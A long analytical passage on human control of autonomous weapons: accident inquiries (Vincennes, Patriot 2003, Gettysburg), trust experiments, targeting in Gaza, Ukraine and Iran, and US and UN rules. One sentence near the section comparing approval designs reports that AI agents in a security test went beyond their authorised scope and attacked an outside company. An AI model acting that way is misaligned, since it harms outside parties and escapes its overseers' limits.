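A wargame could test how well humans control these designs before anyone builds the formations. Commanders would study and sign a system's limits, then predict what it would do in twenty situations they had not rehearsed. If they predicted no better than officers who had never read the limits, their signatures would be poor evidence of control. The organisers could also cut the communications link partway through and change the political orders, then count the lawful targets each design missed and the attacks it carried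 out after they had been cancelled.

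## What accidents, experiments and current wars show

The proposals for commanding machines by intent or by permission have little or no combat record, so the evidence has to come from older weapons, experiments, and what governments and journalists have disclosed about current wars. Accident inquiries are the most detailed source, because investigators can compare a system's recordings with what its crew said and did. Four of the five cases in the table come from air defence. In the fifth, no machine identified the target.

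| Case | What the machine did | What people decided | How long they had | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked an airliner correctly | The captain fired after his crew misreported it as a diving fighter | About 4 minutes from the captain's first warning, under 1 minute at the end | Reports within the ship; before that, planning for airline traffic |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Classified a British jet as a missile | The crew accepted this and fired | About 1 minute | Criteria, training and communications, all settled beforehand |
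| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Classified a US jet as a ballistic missile | A command post prepared launchers to fire | Unclear | Between the command post and the launchers |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Identification and data links failed to mark US jets as friendly | The ship fired at two of them | Unclear before firing; almost 5 minutes passed without an order to stop | Maintenance and joint training, then the order to stop |
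| Rangers in Afghanistan, 2009 | Nothing | A platoon leader authorised fire at the wrong place | Unclear | The platoon's picture of where its own side was |

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and the captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds later. He had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had a jammed gun. Crist estimated that the captain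 effectively had less than a minute to decide.

The crew made the errors. Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the airliner correctly throughout, and its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its airway and transmitting a civilian code. The designers had left the job of identifying the type of aircraft to people, and the captain himself turned the firing key.

- An operator who was checking the aircraft's identification signal left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, when he should have moved the setting along with the aircraft. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He reported an Iranian F-14 fighter, and although the ship never received that signal again, the label stayed.
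- The sailor who coordinated the air picture repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while his own console showed it climbing. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening misperceives the data that do not fit.
- The captain's adviser on air warfare passed on the false report without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb.

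The crew disregarded a machine that was right, so automation bias does not explain these errors. The adviser told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant nothing to him. Some of the equipment's limits made matters worse, because the range setting did not follow the target automatically and the large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude as it changed. More automation at those two points would have given the captain more control over what he was about to do, as defenders of delegation would predict.

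The ship also used a form of layered control among people. The captain practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own authority unless the commander overrules them. He watched the gunboats and relied on his adviser for a summary of the air picture. The arrangement failed because a false report went up the chain of command and nobody compared it with the raw data. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that changes the picture just as the captain is about to fire.

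Crist thought the false report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked, and the captain had to treat any unidentified aircraft flying straight at him as a threat. If Crowe is right, perfect reporting in the last minute might not have saved the airliner, and the decisions that mattered came earlier.

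The inquiry contains much evidence about those earlier decisions. The ship was fighting close to an airfield that airliners and fighters shared, so its long-range radar gave much less warning than it otherwise could. The regional command first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June, five days before the shooting. Flight 655 was on the list but took off 27 minutes late. The briefing for newly arrived ships covered airline traffic only in general terms. Commanders had also been warned on 8 June, when another US ship ordered a British Airways flight to turn and nearly caused a collision with a second airliner. They had almost four weeks to improve how ships recognised and contacted airliners, while the captain had only minutes to decide. Crowe did not blame the commanders and held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

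The crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency negligent. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* says it is doubtful that the pilot heard the warnings, since he was probably listening to air traffic control during his climb. It adds that the navy later judged only one warning clear enough, and that another ship sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

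### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Fifteen years later, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by accepting a machine's incorrect classification. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading directly for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. US Central Command's investigators also found that the soldiers had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

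The British board traced the accident to conditions that were in place before the Tornado appeared on the battery's radar.

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.
- The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training dealt with generic threats and paid little attention to false alarms.
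- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers saw little of the wider air picture. They had also not loaded one of the codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of the batteries' positions and fields of fire.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show.

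The computer and the soldiers both operated within the limits set for them, but those limits were wrong. The board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the soldiers had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But a rule to wait would leave less time to intercept a real missile.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had told a command centre that they detected an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The batteries may have shared a software fault, so the second report may not have independently confirmed the first. Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures but did not publish details. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the findings took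 more than 20 months to appear.

A fuller account comes second-hand from ARI, a US advocacy group, which cites a 2017 study of Patriot by John Hawley, a specialist in how soldiers work with equipment. After the Tornado's loss, the army ordered launchers to remain on standby so that they could not fire until someone took a deliberate step. When the batteries reported a missile, the officer directing them ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system then engaged automatically. He either did not know that it would or forgot under pressure, so he made the decision the army had added without understanding its effect.

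### Friendly aircraft and false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The Board attributed the friendly-fire deaths partly to the system being poorly suited to this war. Its procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but only those nine missiles arrived, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

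The ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles affects how far a crew can trust an alarm. Suppose that the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would have made up less than half a per cent of the total. With identical software, a crew should hesitate over an alarm in the first case but could reasonably trust one in the second.

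No crew can work this out in the minute before it fires. A headquarters can, because it knows roughly how many friendly aircraft are flying and how many missiles the enemy has, and it can change the firing mode from day to day. The case therefore supports leaving the choice of firing mode to this slower layer, provided that the people there actually make it. In 2003 the procedures were still those for a heavy attack.

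The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. More involvement alone would have done little to help the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, because they had no transponder reply and a poor view of the airspace. The Board also found that the main identification system had performed very badly, and said it was puzzled that years of poor results in exercises had never led to a robust fix.

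*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, traced the errors to earlier problems in development, training and staffing. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and soldiers were not warned about it in training. Over two decades, new functions had gradually turned the crew from operators into supervisors, while the army continued to drill them in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. An army inquiry that Hawley quotes concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

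Hawley's explanation comes from documents, interviews and observation of training, and nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time. It closely fits the critics' account of automation bias, except that the critics describe trust that grows as operators see a machine succeed. These crews had seen few real engagements, and their trust came largely from instructors and from the system's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War. Because training contributed to their excessive trust, different training could presumably reduce it.

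### USS Gettysburg

A more recent case raises the question of whether people can stop a mistake once it has begun. Late on 21 December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in the Red Sea, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

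Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* summarises the navy's investigation. Transponder identification and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system labelled the two jets "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

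That officer had the authority and the means to stop the firing, and the radio call gave him a strong reason to do so, but he apparently did not understand what was happening. The time needed to judge a report can therefore be the longest delay in the timing condition for control between layers, even when the report is four words long.

Investigators again found causes well above the ship in the chain of command. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that two days of sailing as a group had left no time to learn from mistakes. The captain had not expected strike aircraft to switch to defending the fleet that night. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, had far longer to notice problems than the crew had to identify the jets, but he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk created by faulty equipment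 and limited practice.

### A human error without a machine

Accidents with automated weapons show little about automation unless one also considers the mistakes people make without it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but it hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

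The sources agreed, as the two Patriot batteries had, but the soldiers' reports may not have been independent of the intercepts. Tired soldiers who have heard that the enemy is near may be more likely to see an enemy in any movement. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines decide in close combat, because he believes they calculate probabilities but cannot judge a person's intent from context.

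Ramos's own case supports his first point more directly than his second, because it shows a person misjudging but cannot show whether a machine would have done better or worse. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where he considers the surroundings structured and predictable. But the sky is easy to interpret only when few friendly or civilian aircraft are in it. The Tornado was at almost 18,000 feet, and the Iranian airliner was in a marked airway.

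People also fire on their own side's machines. In a third Patriot incident in 2003, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. These cases don't provide a human error rate to compare with Patriot's, because nobody counted how many times soldiers or pilots faced a similar choice and got it right.

### Experiments on trust and time

Experiments can count correct decisions as well as errors. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

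People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least experience of it were slightly inclined to distrust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an officer more likely to defer to it, at least for a while. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

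The experiment has two limits as evidence about armed forces. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random but could not do the same with participants' knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or confidence. The participants were also members of the public responding on a screen, who faced no attack and had no commander to answer to. Hawley's account of Patriot crews is at least consistent with the result, since the soldiers knew how to operate the system but had not learned in which situations it failed.

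ARI wants the US Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before most autonomous attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. It bases this partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers in automated cars can grasp a traffic scene. ARI interprets the study as showing that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the scene, and gain little after about seven.

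Judging by the accidents, such a minimum would rarely change the outcome. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the official British figure, which is about twelve times as long as ARI proposes. ARI, again citing Hawley's later study, gives them less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the official figure is the better evidence. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training and good displays. A driver can also look out of the window, whereas an air defence crew sees only what its sensors and links supply, so extra seconds help the crew only if they bring new information.

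### Reviewing targets in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long people spend checking an AI system's recommendations is twenty seconds. It comes from the war in Gaza and rests on unnamed sources. The Israeli intelligence officers whom Hill and Gerras cite on Lavender spoke to *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli publication, which reported their accounts in April 2024. They said the check served mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No public inquiry has settled the matter.

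If the officers' figures are right, the shortage of time was largely due to staffing. At twenty seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Ten people could have spent ten minutes on each name, thirty times as long, and finished in about 77 days. Even ten minutes may be too little to judge whether someone is a lawful target.

### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

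In Ukraine, jamming takes away human control over the last part of an attack, whether or not commanders want this. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming constantly cut pilots off from Ukrainian attack drones. Some units responded by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which can't be jammed but can break. Others use drones that continue by themselves if the link fails in the last kilometre. The software that guides them may hold a library of permitted targets.

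At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that last kilometre in 36 seconds. If a pilot has chosen a vehicle and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the pilot gives up control much as someone firing a homing missile does. If the software may pick any vehicle that matches its library, the critics' objection about distance from the target fully applies. Horowitz's description fits either case, and he gives no figures for how many drones can do this or how often they hit the wrong target.

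The practice shows that a force can limit a drone's independent action to a short final stage and still benefit from it. That limit may not last, because an enemy that can jam signals over the last kilometre will try to jam them over the last five, and each extension gives the drone's owner a reason to let the software do more.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States has confirmed less about its use of AI against Iran than newspapers have reported. ARI cites press reports that analysts used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI tool for finding targets. According to those reports, this let US forces strike at a pace people alone could not have sustained. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV in June 2026 also reports that the military used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the military's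 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Both accounts may be true, since a person can approve every target that software supplies. Neither the official statement nor the press reports give review times, rejection rates or the number of recommendations each analyst handled. Without these figures, nobody outside the military can tell whether the analysts were exercising judgment or just approving the software's recommendations.

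In the deadliest known error of the campaign, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The Bloomberg article reports no finding on whether AI played a part. ARI mentions targeting mistakes in Iran as a reason to doubt that analysts can assess AI recommendations properly, but it does not show that AI caused any of them. The strike should not count as evidence for either side until investigators say whether the error arose in the data, the choice of target, the approval or the weapon's flight.

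Several targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation might prevent some errors. A program could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, adding automation without removing any human decision.

According to ARI, Maven's image recognition was first trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When US forces used it to track refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukrainian terrain. Users noticed the problem because the results were poor and nobody's life depended on an instant decision. If a weapon had the same fault, its operators might discover it only after the weapon hit the wrong target.

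### Approval of each engagement compared with control between layers

In several of these accidents, people died even though a person decided to fire or could have intervened. The accidents strongly support a claim that Wood and his critics share, that approving or supervising an attack is not the same as controlling it. They do not show that automation by itself reduces control, because although the Patriot crews should have doubted their machines, the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe its own.

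The inquiries also support the idea that slower decisions determine much of what happens in the last minute. But commanders had weeks or years to repair transponders, distribute airline schedules, tighten classification criteria and train ships together, and they often did not. Dividing control by time frame gives people at the slower layers time to act, but doesn't ensure that they will. It also depends on machines staying within their limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security test had gone beyond their authorised scope and attacked an outside company.

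Accident records are biased because nobody investigates when a person correctly holds fire. A few such decisions are recorded by chance. The captain of the Vincennes had said he would engage the airliner at 20 miles, but at first he held fire because his ship detected no radar emissions from it. The day before, another US ship had warned away an Iranian F-14 without shooting. If people often prevent errors in this way, accident records make human approval look worse than it is.

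There are also too few cases to compare designs. Hawley reports that two of the eleven US Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two errors come to about one in 20,000. Both figures can fairly be quoted, but they don't show what would have happened if people had controlled the batteries differently.

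No published field trial appears to have compared human approval of each engagement with control between layers under the same conditions. If one design hit a friendly aircraft in 10 per cent of engagements and the other in 5 per cent, researchers would need about 435 engagements under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the same crews took part repeatedly, because decisions by the same crew resemble one another. Simulators could provide that many engagements, but live exercises could not. The organisers would also have to keep hostile contacts rare, even though this would make the trial longer. In 2003 there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and if half the contacts in a trial were hostile, researchers would miss false alarms like those that killed the Tornado's crew.

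## What current rules require of human control

Governments have had to write rules without knowing how human approval of each engagement compares with control between layers. A rule can require a person to decide on each engagement, require people to set limits on a weapon, or only hold someone responsible for what it does. US policy relies mainly on limits and responsibility, and the main treaty proposals would not require a person to approve each engagement either. States agree that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, but there are almost no binding international standards specifically for these weapons, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

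### US Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Cook (2019) quotes the original definitions in *Taming Killer Robots*, and the revision largely kept them. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Harpy fits this definition. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, as with the Phalanx in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous system engages only specific targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. Homing air-to-air missiles are semi-autonomous.

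US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, require a person to approve each engagement, or ban any class of weapon outright.

The directive's limits on time and area are more concrete. Under the 2023 version, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. People therefore exercise control mainly by setting these bounds. The directive gives no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so a nine-hour search over a whole province could comply if the commander intended it. It also does not require the weapon to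 stop when the situation changes. A drone with orders until 18:00 that received no signal about a 13:00 ceasefire would still be within its time limit if it attacked at 13:20.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the legal journal Just Security in July 2026, criticizes the definitions and calls for an update, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Much can depend on the wording, as with the phrase "specific groups of targets". The CBU-105 counts as semi-autonomous because its crew selects a group of vehicles. If "every tank in this valley" were also a specific group, a commander could make a loitering munition semi-autonomous just by describing its targets differently.

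Definitions also conflict over supervised weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the person watching it has too little opportunity to intervene. A Phalanx whose crew has a few seconds to react might therefore be supervised under the Pentagon's definition but fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to the Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. That period ended by late September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

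### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later reviewed a copy. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future says that, in current practice, a human in the loop initiates actions. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person onto the loop. It gives the familiar argument from speed and adds that rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages are a forecast and do not authorise any particular weapon, but they can influence what the services ask for because staff officers use doctrine to plan and train.

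The same edition warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. An appendix on automation makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. This responsibility is the only part of the present arrangement that the doctrine would clearly preserve if the forces adopted completely autonomous systems.

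The Pentagon's public position sounds stricter. In a statement to Bloomberg, it promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not define "critical". If firing at each incoming missile is a critical decision, using the Phalanx in automatic mode breaks the promise. But if the critical decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic, the promise only requires a person to set the bounds. Officials could also argue that the statement doesn't cover the gun's older software, because it concerns the department's "AI technologies" and that software is not AI. A press statement also does not bind commanders as a directive does, and the directive allows weapons that operate with nobody in the loop.

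### The Senate committee's rules

Congress may put some of this policy into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that supports autonomous weapons, and even urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI, while adding detail to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Under the committee's text, systems would have to:

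- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

These rules would put a person on the loop, which the directive requires only of weapons in its supervised class. They could be hard to apply to a loitering munition without a data link. A timer does not let anyone supervise the operation, though the munition's makers might argue that it is a way to end it. An air force that took the requirement literally would have to fit a link, which an enemy could jam.

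The committee also wants a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help correct the bias in accident records. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might not have the staff to do this.

The text is much stricter about nuclear weapons. It forbids using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, so a person would have to make that decision each time. It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Software could therefore still shape the options a president chooses from.

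None of this was law in early October. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that the final act was still open, and that it was unclear whether Congress would keep another part of the Senate draft, which creates a command for robotic systems. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had already ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The army's guidance, issued the next day, called for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028.

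### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set conditions. Anthropic, whose AI tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department because it insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that a human should make the final decision to use force. The second condition means a person must decide in each engagement, which is more than the directive requires.

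The company's two reasons could lead to different policies. Better test results might remove the objection about reliability but would not affect the belief that a person should make the decision. A supplier's condition covers only its own products, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor.

### Meaningful human control and Cook's test

Supporters of a treaty have often proposed meaningful human control as its central standard, for the moral and legal reasons that Article 36 and others give. Cook places the proposal between two older positions. Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could never comply with the law of war, partly because fighters without uniforms can be recognised only by their intentions, which a machine without emotions could not read. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves, though soldiers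 can use them unlawfully, as they can any weapon. Cook agrees with Schmitt and Thurnher about the existing law, but he believes that weapons which choose their own targets are a fundamental departure and need an additional standard.

He would accept meaningful human control as that standard, but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". He objects that an officer who has to approve a weapon cannot tell from the phrase whether the weapon meets the standard, and that two governments can both endorse the phrase while fielding very different weapons. He proposes to assess each system by time, geography and discernment.

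The factors correspond roughly to how long a weapon acts alone, over how large an area, and how well it tells one object from another. A Phalanx does well on the first two because each engagement takes seconds and happens close to the ship. It distinguishes objects crudely, but the crew can compensate by keeping friendly aircraft away. A Harpy does worse because it can search for up to two and a half hours, according to Cook, and cannot assess what surrounds the radar it finds.

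A sea mine covers a small area and may distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat, but it can wait for months, so anyone applying the test must decide whether good results on two factors excuse a bad one on the third. The test still improves on the bare phrase because officers can measure time and area, and can estimate discernment in trials. Under the test, people set the bounds but do not have to approve each attack, so it is compatible with Wood's defence of weapons off the loop.

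### The Red Cross's proposed prohibitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains the wording it proposed.

The negotiators' draft already prohibited unpredictable LAWS, those whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC would add a ban on LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these LAWS would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.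 It also fears that armed groups would acquire them and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

A further provision would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC supports this restriction because other objects, such as a bus that has stopped carrying troops, may regain civilian protection before the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained the restriction, but negotiators removed it.

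These are limits on what people may tell a machine to attack, so they apply when people set its bounds. They would rule out much that the directive permits. In Ukraine, for example, a drone that chose among vehicles on its own could attack tanks but not the civilian pickup trucks that soldiers drive. The restriction does not address the risk to anyone near the target, so people would still have to limit where and how long the weapon searches, or watch it.

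### What the UN expert group agreed

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met for a total of 30 days to draft elements of a possible instrument.

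The passages on human control grew weaker in successive drafts. A November 2024 version would have prohibited LAWS that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. This is the central question for layered control. The next draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, kept the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but put it in a separate provision after the prohibitions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. That move would have made it easier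 to argue that the phrase added to existing law.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised the elements a week later in a meeting that the UN transcribed automatically under the title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both. People must also be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate added that control may be direct or indirect, which answers the chair's 2025 question by allowing people to exercise control through limits they set beforehand.

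The chair, the United States and Türkiye all spoke of "control and human judgment". The December draft had the two nouns in the opposite order, so "human" described both. In the new order it clearly describes only "judgment", and a government might argue that a machine can supply the control. France's delegate, however, took the text to reaffirm that humans control autonomous systems.

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put its interpretation on record. It said that paragraph 36(d), one of the provisions on control, allows a system to act by itself within mission parameters that a human has authorised. On this interpretation, the text creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct control at every phase. Türkiye also denied that the duties in the text, including legal reviews of weapons, reflect settled customary law that binds every state. Cook, by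 contrast, writes that lawyers widely consider such reviews a customary duty.

The group's description of LAWS excludes weapons that engage a specific group of targets chosen by people. The chair clarified one of the ambiguities in the US definitions by explaining that this means a group the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the machine selects which objects to attack, the weapon counts as a LAWS. The description would therefore exclude a CBU-105 released over an identified column but include a munition searching a valley for any tank. It also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

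Several governments regretted what the text left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. In August the ICRC had asked the group to keep all the detail on how people exercise judgment and control. Panama said afterwards that some practical guidance on this was missing. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters. That gap matters for layered control because a commander's limits don't constrain a machine that can change them.

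### The review conference of November 2026

In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The CCW's review conference in Geneva then had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted binding rules within a year.

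*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of the final night. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and later dropped the reference to binding elements. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Early on 21 November the conference agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

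The expert group now has two years, until late 2028, to develop the instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" that kept a treaty possible, A News reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold expects further delay and thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The decision fits all three descriptions because it leaves both a treaty and a set of guidelines possible, and any party can veto either one.

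The United States argues that the law of war already governs these weapons, and it prefers something closer to guidelines. In September its delegate asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. He also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice. This position is consistent, because clarifying a law is different from adding to it, but the United States thereby concedes that the existing rules leave important questions open, such as when an attack begins and how long one may last.

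Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and says that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm that the law of war tries to prevent. That claim needs a comparison with human error rates, which the public record does not provide. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. If each state also defined control for itself, other governments would have no standard for calling its weapons uncontrolled.

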